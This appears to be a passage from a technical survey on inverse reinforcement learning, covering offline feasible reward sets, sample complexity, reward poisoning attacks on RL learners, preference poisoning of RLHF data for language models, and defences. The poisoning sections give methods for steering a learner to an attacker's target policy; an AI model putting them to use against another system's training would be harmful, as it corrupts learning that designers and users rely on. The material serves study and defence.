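So far the observer has known how the environment works. In offline IRL, the observer has only a fixed collection of trajectories and can't experiment or ask the expert for more. Lazzati and colleagues study this problem for tasks that last H steps, with an expert that takes one action in each state. They assume one dataset of the expert's trajectories and another from a "behavioural policy" that takes the expert's actions and perhaps others, so the second dataset can include the results of actions the expert doesn't take.

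Earlier work defined a reward as feasible if it makes the expert's action optimal in every state, including those the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert's policy achieve the highest return from its starting states. The same distinction applies to the two rooms, even though they have no fixed end. For an expert that starts in B and would move if it were in A, the older definition allows x up to 0.5 and the newer one allows x up to 1, including ties in both cases. The older set is smaller, but finding it requires knowing what the expert would do in A.

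Even the newer set is usually impossible to learn from offline data. To check that an alternative action is no better than the expert's, the observer has to know where it leads. If no trajectory contains the action, more data of the same kind won't help. Lazzati and colleagues therefore look for two other sets:

- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition model that agrees with the data.
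- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under at least one such model.

The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable sets bound it more tightly. If the behavioural policy tries every action in every state at every step, all three sets are the same.

With data from the expert alone, the sub-feasible set is very restrictive. Suppose the expert starts in A, the true value of x is 0.4, and the other rewards are as before. The expert moves to B, giving up 0.4 now to get 1 per step later. The observer has never seen anyone take the action "stay" in A, so the observer can't rule out that it also leads to B. If it did, the expert should have taken it, collecting the 0.4 and still reaching B. The expert's real reward is therefore not in the sub-feasible set.

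In general, every reward function in this set assigns the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. Such a function can't represent an alternative that gives more reward now but has bad consequences later, and Lazzati and colleagues conclude that this brings IRL close to copying the expert. Data on the alternatives can fix the problem. Once the observer sees that staying in A leads back to A, the reward with x = 0.4 enters the sub-feasible set.

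This caution does not rule out rewards for a target policy that agrees with the expert in the visited states. A reward of 0 for the target's actions and −1 for all others makes the target uniquely optimal. It also makes the expert's behaviour optimal under any transition probabilities, so it always belongs to the sub-feasible set, the most conservative set that an observer can learn.

### How much data it takes

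Lazzati and colleagues' IRLO algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting and computes the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets as if the estimates were exact. Their PIRLO algorithm allows for errors in the estimates by considering every transition model within a margin of error. It keeps a reward in the sub-feasible set only if the reward belongs there under all of these models, and removes one from the super-feasible set only if it belongs there under none of them. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimated sets, even when data are limited. PIRLO can thus classify any proposed reward as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or undecided.

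The expert's trajectories only need to include each state the expert reaches and the action it takes there. The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, but it does depend on how rare the rarest state is. A state that appears in 1% of trajectories has about a 5% chance of being absent from 300 of them. The behavioural data are used to estimate probabilities, so the number of behavioural trajectories needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed distance between the estimated and the correct sets.

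Zhao and colleagues instead treat the recipe as a function that turns each choice of values and margins into a reward, and try to learn the whole function. Their algorithm computes the reward from the estimated transition probabilities, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with less data. With high probability, the estimated reward therefore never exceeds the exact one for the same values and margins. A learner that optimises it is less likely to head for a poorly observed part of the environment because of an estimation error.

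The table gives the number of trajectories each method needs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C measures how poorly the data cover the policy of interest. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy reaches. ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of any of these combinations, and ρ_E is the smallest for those on the expert's path. M is the largest number of states the behavioural policy can reach at any one step.

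| Method | Sufficient | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | H⁴S²C/ε² | H²SC·min(S,A)/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA·min(S,A)/ε² |
| IRLO, behavioural data | H³ZM/ε² + 1/ρ | not known |
| PIRLO, behavioural data | as IRLO, plus H⁶M/(ρ_E ε²) | not known |

The error ε means different things in different rows, so the table can't show which method is best. Zhao and colleagues compare the values that two rewards assign to a policy, while Lazzati and colleagues compare the rewards directly. Lazzati and colleagues also object that the older feasible set, which Zhao and colleagues aim for, is an unrealistic target when the data cover only part of the environment.

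Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but their guarantee holds separately for each choice of values and margins and doesn't identify which choice describes the expert. The penalty doesn't identify it either. If all the data come from B, both actions in A receive the same maximum penalty, so the penalty gives an agent in A no reason to prefer either action.

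In the online version, the learner explores the environment itself and sees what the expert would do in each state it reaches, so one visit to A would show that the expert moves out of it. Some earlier work assumed even better access through a generative model, a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), the first minimax lower bound, which is a limit that no algorithm can beat in the worst case, came from a study that assumed a generative model. An algorithm from that study, US-IRL, matches the bound.

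All these bounds grow with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* extends efficient IRL to much larger problems by scoring each reward instead of testing whether it is feasible. The score measures how far the expert's return falls short of the best return under that reward. For the demonstrator in B, a reward with x = 1.5 has a shortfall of 0.5, because leaving would yield 2.5 instead of 2. The reward with x = 0.6 has a shortfall of zero, so it is perfectly compatible.

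*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that d parameters determine the reward. With deterministic transitions, the squared error in these parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n for n expert trajectories, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The result requires the trajectories to carry some information about every parameter.

### What algorithms assume about unvisited states

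An algorithm that returns a single reward function must assign rewards to unvisited states, and these determine what a learner does there. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* sets the reward of every unobserved state-action pair to zero. If the data cover the environment well enough, the expert's return is close to optimal under every reward function in the estimated set, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. This guarantee covers only the expert's return from its own starting states, so it doesn't show that zero is the right reward for the unobserved pairs.

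*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes averaging over the feasible rewards. The feasible set is unbounded, so taking an average requires choosing which part of the set to include. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can make some policies optimal for more of the included rewards than others, even though the limit seems neutral. The paper instead limits the values and advantages so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the included rewards.

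For an optimal expert, the resulting average is very simple, up to scale and an added constant. In visited states it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. In unvisited states, the algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/A, where A is the number of actions. It needs enough trajectories to see every state the expert visits, and

N ≥ log(number of visited states / δ) / p

is sufficient to find the average exactly with probability 1 − δ. Here p is the probability that a trajectory includes the state the expert visits least often, and each trajectory must have at least as many steps as there are states. With 100 visited states, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 760 trajectories are enough.

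For the demonstrator in B, this gives 1 for staying in B, 0 for leaving it and 0.5 for either action in A. An agent that starts in A gets 1.5 by moving to B and staying there, compared with 1.25 if it first waits one step, so it moves, as it should under the true reward. But it does so only because the method favours places where the demonstrator has been. If the true reward were instead 10 for staying in A and −9 for leaving B, the demonstrator's behaviour and the average would be the same. The agent would then leave A and get a return of 1, when it could have got 20 by staying.

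## Reward poisoning: the smallest change that makes a target policy optimal

An observer who has seen demonstrations only in room B could mistakenly infer a reward of 0.6 for staying in A, which would keep an agent there forever. Someone could also set this reward on purpose. Reward poisoning means altering the rewards a learner receives so that it adopts a target policy.

An attacker can poison rewards whenever they come from people the learner's designer doesn't control. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of recommendation systems that learn from clicks and purchases, and chatbots that learn from users' reactions. It also mentions Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

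An attacker starts with an original reward instead of the demonstrations an IRL observer has to fit. Large changes to that reward may require more resources or be easy to notice, so the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy optimal.

### The nearest reward

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, state this as an optimisation problem. Let R̄ be the original reward, π† the target policy and ε > 0 a margin. The attacker chooses the reward R that minimises

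‖R − R̄‖ₚ

subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π,

where ρ(π) is the average reward per step that π collects under R. The norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all state-action pairs, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

With 100 states and two actions there are about 10³⁰ policies, too many to check one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are |S|(|A| − 1) of these, or 100 in this case.

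To see why, suppose the target beats each neighbour by at least ε. A policy is optimal if no single switch of action improves it, so the target is optimal. Now take any other policy, and in each state allow only its action and the target's. As long as the policy isn't optimal, switching to the target's action in some state improves it. Repeating this improves the policy until it differs from the target in only one state, which makes it a neighbour. The original policy is no better than that neighbour, so it also falls short of the target by at least ε.

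This argument holds only if every policy keeps visiting every state, which Rakhsha and colleagues assume. Otherwise, a mistake in a state the agent never reaches would not lower its average reward.

Each policy's average reward is linear in R, so the constraints are linear and standard software can solve the problem. Solving it took 0.01 seconds for an environment with four states and 0.8 seconds for one with 100. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the rewards for actions the target policy doesn't take until that policy is optimal. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, extends the method to discounted rewards.

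### The cheapest attack in the two rooms

Suppose the target policy is to stay in both rooms. An agent that always stays never sees the other room, so the two-room example doesn't meet the assumption above. The attacker can still compare the action values in each room. Staying in A forever yields 2R(A,stay). Moving to B and staying there yields R(A,move) + R(B,stay). The target is therefore optimal in A if

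2R(A,stay) − R(A,move) − R(B,stay) ≥ 0.

Under the true reward, the left-hand side is −1. The matching condition for B, 2R(B,stay) − R(B,move) − R(A,stay) ≥ 0, already holds with 1 to spare. The attacker has to make up a shortfall of 1 in room A, and the best way to do it depends on how the attacker measures the change:

| Method | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Cost of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
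| No change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Smallest ℓ1 change | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Target's rewards fixed | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R(A,stay) has twice the weight of the other rewards in the condition, so the ℓ1 solution changes only that reward. The ℓ2 solution changes each reward in proportion to its weight, and the ℓ∞ solution changes all three by the same amount. In the last row, the attacker may not alter the rewards for the target's own actions, so they must make up the whole shortfall by lowering the reward for moving out of A. Making staying better than moving by 0.1, rather than equal to it, increases the shortfall from 1 to 1.1, so the change in every row is 10% larger.

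Rakhsha and colleagues bound the cost for environments in general. If π′ is the neighbour that takes action a in state s, and μ′(s) is the share of its time that it spends in s, they define

χ(s,a) = max( 0, (ρ(π′) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ′(s) ),

using the original reward. This is how far the reward for a has to fall for the target to beat π′ by ε. The division by μ′(s) is needed because the lower reward affects π′ only while it is in s. Lowering every reward by its χ is the cheapest attack that leaves the target's own rewards alone. A less restricted attacker can't do worse, so

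(α/2) max χ ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

The number α measures how much the possible next states of any two state-action pairs overlap. It is zero in the two rooms, so the lower bound is useless there. Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks in a chain of four states where each action has a 10% chance of sending the agent to a random state. In that chain α is 0.1, so for the ℓ∞ norm the upper bound is still 20 times the lower bound.

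They also considered attackers who change the transition probabilities instead of the rewards. Such attacks can fail because, for example, if all rewards are equal, no change in the transitions can make one policy better than another. In the four-state chain, attacks on the transitions became impossible for margins above 0.85, while attacks on the rewards worked for every margin they tried.

### Attacking a learner step by step

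So far the agent has received the whole poisoned reward function and then computed its best policy. A learner that explores the environment receives one reward at a time instead, and each reward the attacker alters adds to the size of the attack, so a different attack is smallest.

Suppose an attacker wants a learner to stay in room A, and the learner spends 1,000 steps there, staying on 990 and leaving on ten. Raising the reward for staying by 0.5 changes the rewards by 495 in total, because the change applies every time the learner stays. Lowering the reward for leaving by 1 changes them by only 10 in total. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged when they attack this kind of learner.

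The cost then depends on how often the learner departs from the target. A learner's regret is the reward it loses over time compared with the best policy, and good algorithms keep it growing more slowly than the number of steps T. Under the poisoned rewards, the target is the best policy and departures from it are costly, so a learner with low regret can't depart often. The expected number of departures is at most

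K = (μ_max/ε) ( E[Regret(T)] + 2‖V‖∞ ),

where μ_max is the largest of the μ′(s) and ‖V‖∞ reflects how much the target's starting state matters. The expected total cost is at most K times the largest χ. If regret grows as √T, the average cost per step shrinks as 1/√T, so a learner that runs 100 times longer costs a tenth as much per step.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on UCRL, a standard learning algorithm, without using any knowledge of how it works. The learner came to follow the target policy, and the attacker's average change per step fell towards zero. But with attacks that minimise the one-off change, the total change grew in proportion to time.

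### A limit on each change

An attacker may also be limited to changing each reward by at most Δ. Zhang and colleagues study this case for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and adjusts one after every step.

If every reward is off by at most Δ, every action value is eventually off by at most Δ/(1 − γ). Two actions can therefore move towards each other by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Let G be the largest amount, over all states, by which the optimal action beats the target's action under the true reward. The attacker can't enforce the target if

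Δ < (1 − γ)G/2.

For the opposite result, Zhang and colleagues construct an attack. They raise the values of the target's actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lower those of all other actions by the same amount, and work out the matching rewards from the Bellman equation. No reward changes by more than Δ, and the target becomes optimal if

Δ > (1 + γ)G/2.

In the two rooms, G is 0.5, so attacks are impossible when Δ is below 0.125 and possible when it is above 0.375. The table of costs shows that the actual threshold for an attack with fixed rewards is 0.25, which lies between the two bounds. The upper bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, so the gap widens as future rewards matter more. This ratio is 3 in the two rooms and 19 in a five-state chain that Zhang and colleagues use, where γ is 0.9 and the bounds are 0.0069 and 0.132. They also found successful attacks on the chain with Δ = 0.1, which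 is between these bounds.

They conclude that designers can protect a learner by choosing rewards that make the best action clearly better than the others. Multiplying all rewards by ten would widen that gap, but it would not protect the learner any better if the attacker's limit on changing the rewards also grew tenfold.

Even when an attack is possible, the construction above can be slow because it fixes the poisoned rewards in advance and waits for the learner to try every action in every state, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker instead adjusts the rewards based on the learner's current estimates. It can lead the learner to one state at a time, starting with the most remote, and teach it the target policy's action there before moving on to the next.

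In the five-state chain, the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 left the learner without the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed 30.4 steps, and a version improved by deep reinforcement learning needed 13. Part of the difference comes from allowing larger reward changes. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

The guarantee for adaptive attacks also requires that the attacker care about only a few states. If the learner has two actions and explores at random on 10% of its steps, each additional state multiplies the main term of the bound by 20.

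### Rewards with a fixed range

Some rewards can't take arbitrary values. A rating from 0 to 1, for example, can't be −1, which rules out the last attack in the table for the two rooms. With the target's rewards fixed, staying in A yields 0. Moving to B and staying there yields at least 1, even if the attacker reduces the reward for the move to 0, so no permitted change can make the target optimal.

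Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with the same layout as the two rooms to prove that such impossible cases exist. Each episode lasts two steps, with no discounting. Staying yields 0.25 in the first room and 0.6 in the second, and moving yields 1 in either. The target policy is to stay in both. An agent that starts in the first room gets 0.5 by following the target, but at least 0.6 by moving first and then staying, because the attacker can remove the reward for moving but not the 0.6.

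The attack is impossible only because the attacker may not change the target's rewards. If the attacker could also raise the reward for staying in the first room from 0.25 to 0.31, the target would yield 0.62 and become optimal. But the attacker would then have to add 0.06 on every step that a learner following the target spends in that room, and the total change would grow in proportion to the number of episodes. In this example, the attacker can therefore still mislead the learner despite the range limit, but not with a small total change.

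An attacker who controls the learner's actions as well as its rewards can avoid this problem. Whenever the learner picks an action that differs from the target policy's, the attacker carries out the target's action instead and reports a reward of 0. Rangi and colleagues prove that this works for any target and any learner whose regret grows as √T over T episodes. The total amount of tampering also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no attack can guarantee success with tampering that grows more slowly. If rewards have no fixed range, an attacker can achieve the same rate by altering rewards alone, even without knowing the environment in advance.

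### A test for cheap attacks

These results show that some environments cannot be attacked with small reward changes, but not how to recognise those environments. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers φ(s,a), called features, describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The reward is φ(s,a)·θ for some vector θ. An attacker who replaces θ with θ† may therefore be unable to change the reward for one action without changing the rewards for others.

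An environment is attackable if, for every learner whose average regret tends to zero, some attack makes it follow the target in nearly all episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test is to find the largest possible ε such that

1. the target's action beats every other action by at least ε in every state the target visits,
2. φ(s,a)·θ† = φ(s,a)·θ for the target's action a in each of those states, and
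3. ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d.

Each step of the episode has its own θ and θ†. The second condition means that the attacker doesn't change the rewards while the learner follows the target policy, and the third limits the size of the poisoned rewards. This is a convex programme, so a computer can solve it efficiently. The environment is attackable exactly when the solution, ε*, is positive.

The two rooms illustrate both outcomes. Suppose the reward is the arrival reward, which gives 1 for every step that ends in B, and the only features are "leads to A" and "leads to B". The target is again to stay in whichever room the learner is in. If some episodes start in each room, the target's own actions use both features, which fixes their values. The attacker can't lower the reward for moving to B without also lowering the reward for staying there, so the learner still does better by leaving A, and ε* is negative.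 If every episode starts in A, the target never visits B. The attacker can then attach a negative reward to "leads to B", which changes the rewards the learner receives only when it deviates from the target, so ε* is positive.

The sign of ε* determines whether the attacker can make the target policy clearly best for the learner without changing any rewards when the learner follows it. If ε* is positive, every departure from the target adds at least ε* to the learner's regret. A learner with low regret therefore rarely departs, and the attacker rarely has to change a reward.

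Suppose instead that ε* is negative but an attack can succeed while changing few rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs. Under this attack, it would follow the target in nearly all episodes and receive almost entirely true rewards. Its estimates would then be close to the true rewards for the target's actions and rank those actions at least as high as all others. One could build a solution with ε of at least zero from these estimates, which contradicts the assumption. If ε* is exactly zero, the attacker can achieve only a tie, which doesn't force the learner to follow the target, so these environments count as robust.

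The test also covers the example of Rangi and colleagues when rewards are limited to between 0 and 1. In that example, ε* = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then applied the test to three simulated control tasks, each with a target policy at odds with the task, such as making a two-legged running robot run backwards. Since these tasks aren't linear MDPs, a neural network first learned a linear approximation of each. The approximations varied between training runs, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust approximations and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged the attacks by whether the attacker's total change to the rewards levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target behaviour.

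| Task | Predicted vulnerable: spending levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: target adopted | Predicted robust: spending did not level off | Predicted robust: target not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were therefore right for 97 to 100% of the environments classified as vulnerable and 88 to 95% of those classified as robust. The higher error rate is in the class that matters more to a defender, since up to 12% of the environments classified as robust were vulnerable.

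"Robust" describes the learned approximation, not the task, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the original environment. It also doesn't rule out an attacker who is willing to keep changing the rewards, or one who would settle for a slightly different target. The proof for ε* = 0 covers only attacks of the form specified in the programme.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the environment. For attackers who must first learn it, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack whose cost grows as T^(3/4), provided that several technical conditions hold. If this attack's checks fail, the environment may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

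### Working backwards from a poisoned reward

An agent that suspects poisoning can exploit the attacker's aim of changing the reward as little as possible. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker made the smallest ℓ2 change that gives the target a margin of ε. The agent sees only the poisoned reward, but it can identify the target, which is the optimal policy under that reward. It can also identify the neighbouring policies that score exactly ε below the target, which are the ones whose scores the attacker may have had to lower.

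The true reward must then equal the poisoned reward plus some non-negative multiple of

(occupancy measure of the neighbour) − (occupancy measure of the target)

for each of these neighbours. The agent doesn't know the multiples, so it chooses the policy with the best worst-case return. If a policy's occupancy measure had a negative inner product with one of these differences, its true return could be arbitrarily low. The agent therefore maximises the poisoned return over policies for which none of these inner products is negative. This is a linear programme. For the resulting policy, undoing the attack can only add to the return, which gives the guarantee that its true return is at least as high as its poisoned return.

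The same reasoning works in the two rooms for an agent that starts in A. An attacker who wants staying to beat moving by 0.1 sets the rewards to 0.37 for staying in A, −0.18 for leaving A and 0.82 for staying in B, and keeps the reward for leaving B at 1. The neighbour that leaves A and stays in B then scores exactly 0.1 less than the target. The inner product, η(A,move) + η(B,stay) − 2η(A,stay), must not be negative. The best policy that satisfies this constraint leaves A with probability one half at each step and then stays in B. Its return is 2/3 under both the poisoned and the true reward. Under the true reward, the target would return 0 and the optimal policy 1.

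If nobody had poisoned the reward, always staying in A would be optimal and would return 0.73, so an agent that used this protection would lose about 0.07.

The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures change. Suppose the attacker instead makes the smallest ℓ1 change for a margin of 0.2, which raises the reward for staying in A to 0.6. An agent that assumes an ℓ2 attack chooses the same policy as before and expects a return of at least 1.07. It actually gets 2/3, which is below that bound but still better than the 0 it would have got from the target policy.

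In a four-state chain, Banihashem and colleagues found that the target policy scored −0.42 under the true reward, the defence policy 0.03, and the optimal policy 0.34. The score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the defence limits the loss relative to the optimal policy. When these conditions fail, the defence policy is worse than the target policy under some true rewards.

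The agent needs only an upper limit on the attacker's margin, not its exact value. If it sets the limit too low, the defence returns the target policy and so gives no protection. An attacker who knows this can choose a larger margin, but that requires a larger change to the rewards.

### Poisoned preferences

Language models often learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, so an attacker might alter these choices instead of numerical rewards. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse the effect of reversing some of the choices in an existing dataset. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the choices without first fitting a reward function, and assume that the model's policy is log-linear.

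Poisoning comparisons is harder than poisoning rewards. An attacker can change a reward by any amount, but can only reverse choices in comparisons that the dataset already contains, so some target policies can't be reached. Deciding whether a given target can be reached is NP-hard in general, whereas the nearest poisoned reward can be found by solving a convex programme. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, however, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset is hard to attack.

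Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of reversals needed, which grows in proportion to how strongly the original data would pull the model away from the target. For some datasets, they can certify that no attack with a given number of reversals will succeed. They cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and co-workers, which found that if attackers add new comparisons instead, the number they need grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

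### Teaching with the same mathematics

None of these calculations depends on the attacker's motives. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes studied reward changes as "policy teaching" in 2008, and Rakhsha and colleagues note that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to teaching by an adversary. A well-meaning teacher usually wants a policy that is already optimal under the true reward, and changes the rewards so that the learner finds it sooner.

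In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla require every mistake to reduce the learner's return by at least as much under the new reward as under the original. The target policy therefore stays optimal, and the new reward has no optimal policies that the original lacks. The teacher can also require, for example, that the reward be simple enough for a person to understand. From the remaining rewards, the teacher picks the one expected to improve the learner's current policy the most, and chooses again as the learner progresses. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Devidze also develops a method for agents that design such rewards for themselves.

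In the two rooms, the true reward gives no guidance to a learner that looks only one step ahead, because both actions in A yield 0. The arrival reward gives 1 for leaving A and 0 for staying, so this learner will leave. It also satisfies the teacher's condition, since a mistake in either room lowers the return by 1 instead of 0.5. The reward for sitting still, which gives 0.25 for staying in A and 0 for leaving, has the same optimal policy as the true reward but doesn't satisfy the condition, because staying in A lowers the return by only 0.25. Under this reward, a learner that looks one step ahead would never leave A.

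## Noisy demonstrators and what their choices reveal about the reward

An observer can work out how much better one action is than another by counting a noisy demonstrator's mistakes. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't reveal the size of these margins. Knowing the margins removes most of the freedom to choose a reward that makes another policy optimal.

### Reading margins from frequencies

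For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking the logarithm gives

log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = β ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ).

If β = 1 and the demonstrator stays 90% of the time, staying is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than moving. If it stays 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6. The same equation holds for an MCE demonstrator, with 1/α in place of β and soft action values in place of ordinary ones.

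Rewards are hard to tell apart when the demonstrator's choices have too much noise or too little. With β = 1, the demonstrator leaves A 62% of the time if room B gives a reward of 1 per step and 73% of the time if it gives 2, so the two rewards are easy to distinguish. The rates are much closer together with little noise (99.3% and 99.995% at β = 10) or a lot of noise (50.1% and 50.2% at β = 0.01).

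Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. They also simulated demonstrators in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, where an observer had to pick the true reward from 64 candidates. After 30 steps, observers did better with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at β = 10 than with a perfectly rational one, and better still with one that was too optimistic about its chances. However, they compared the best setting of each kind of irrationality, and the observer knew both the kind and the amount.

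### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown once the observer knows an MCE demonstrator's whole policy. Their Theorem 1 starts with any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then makes π the demonstrator's policy and v its soft value function:

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

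They write f for the reward and λ for α.

If π is the MCE policy for a reward R, then α log π(a|s) = Qsoft(s,a) − Vsoft(s), where Qsoft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Vsoft(s′)]. Substituting the second equation into the first and writing v for Vsoft gives R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], so every reward that produces π has this form.

The other part shows that an agent with this reward really does have the soft value v. Let h(s) = (Vsoft(s) − v(s))/α. Putting the reward into the equation for Vsoft gives

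exp(h(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ E[h(s′)]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so h(s) can't exceed γ times the largest value of h. In the state where h is largest, this means max h ≤ γ max h, so max h is at most 0. The same argument in the state where h is smallest shows that min h is at least 0. Therefore h is 0 everywhere and Vsoft equals v.

The formula closely resembles the recipe for an optimal demonstrator, R(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] − g(s,a), with v in place of Ψ and −α log π(a|s) in place of the margin g(s,a). The term −α log π(a|s) is the gap between the soft value of the state and the action's value, and it is positive even for the best action. The demonstrator's behaviour fixes these gaps, so the observer can choose only v, whereas with an optimal demonstrator the observer could choose both Ψ and the margins.

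Counting gives the same answer. The reward has |S||A| numbers, and the policy fixes only |S|(|A| − 1) of them because its probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves one free number per state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that can change at each step, where there is one free number for each state at each step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the identifiability result to continuous states and actions.

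Suppose an MCE demonstrator with α = 1 stays 90% of the time in both rooms. Since log 0.9 is −0.105 and log 0.1 is −2.303, two choices of v give the following rewards:

| v(A) | v(B) | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.105 | −3.303 | 0.895 | −0.303 |

Under the first reward, the agent likes both rooms equally and dislikes moving. Under the second, staying in B earns 1 more per step than staying in A, but the penalty for moving to B is so large that the agent usually stays in A. Both rewards produce exactly the same policy, so watching the agent for longer won't show which one is right, but observing it under a second discount factor may.

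### The optimal policy is no longer free

The two rewards rank the rooms differently, but the same policy is optimal under both. Without the entropy bonus, that policy is to stay in whichever room the agent is in, and moving once lowers the return by 2.2 under either reward.

They agree because v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next states. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.3 that when rewards may also depend on the next state, a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Both models turn action values into probabilities with an exponential formula, and two sets of values give the same probabilities only if they differ by the same amount for every action in a state. Shaping produces every such difference, and S′-redistribution doesn't change the action values.

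Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so all consistent rewards have the same optimal policies in the same environment. Someone who wants a learner to move between the rooms can choose any v, but staying will always be better by 2.2.

This also lets the observer distinguish the true reward from one that gives 0.6 for staying in A. The behaviour of an optimal demonstrator that never visits A fits both rewards. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes enters A, and with β = 1 it stays there on 38% of its visits under the true reward and 55% under the other.

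For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the optimal action is the most frequent one. This isn't always true of an MCE demonstrator. Suppose α = 1, γ = 0.5 and the demonstrator chooses between two rooms. One has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The other has ten interchangeable actions, which give no reward. The rooms' soft values are 2 and 4.6, so the demonstrator chooses the room with ten actions 79% of the time. Yet under every reward consistent with the demonstrator's policy, the optimal choice is the room with one action. An observer can therefore find the optimal choice by inferring the reward, but not by copying the demonstrator's most frequent action.

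### What the conclusion rests on

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Skalse and colleagues show that trajectories alone leave the rewards unconstrained in states that no trajectory can reach. If someone locks the door between the rooms and the demonstrator starts in B, the observer can no longer learn anything about the rewards in A from the demonstrator's noisy choices.

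The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and this assumption matters more when the demonstrator is better. If a demonstrator moves on 10 of 100 visits to a room, the estimated difference between staying and moving is 2.2, with a standard error of about 0.33. If it moves only once in 1,000 visits on average, the observer needs about 9,000 visits for the same accuracy. The estimate is infinite until the demonstrator has moved once. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for finite data, but they apply to reconstructing the one reward that a least-squares rule selects from all the consistent ones.

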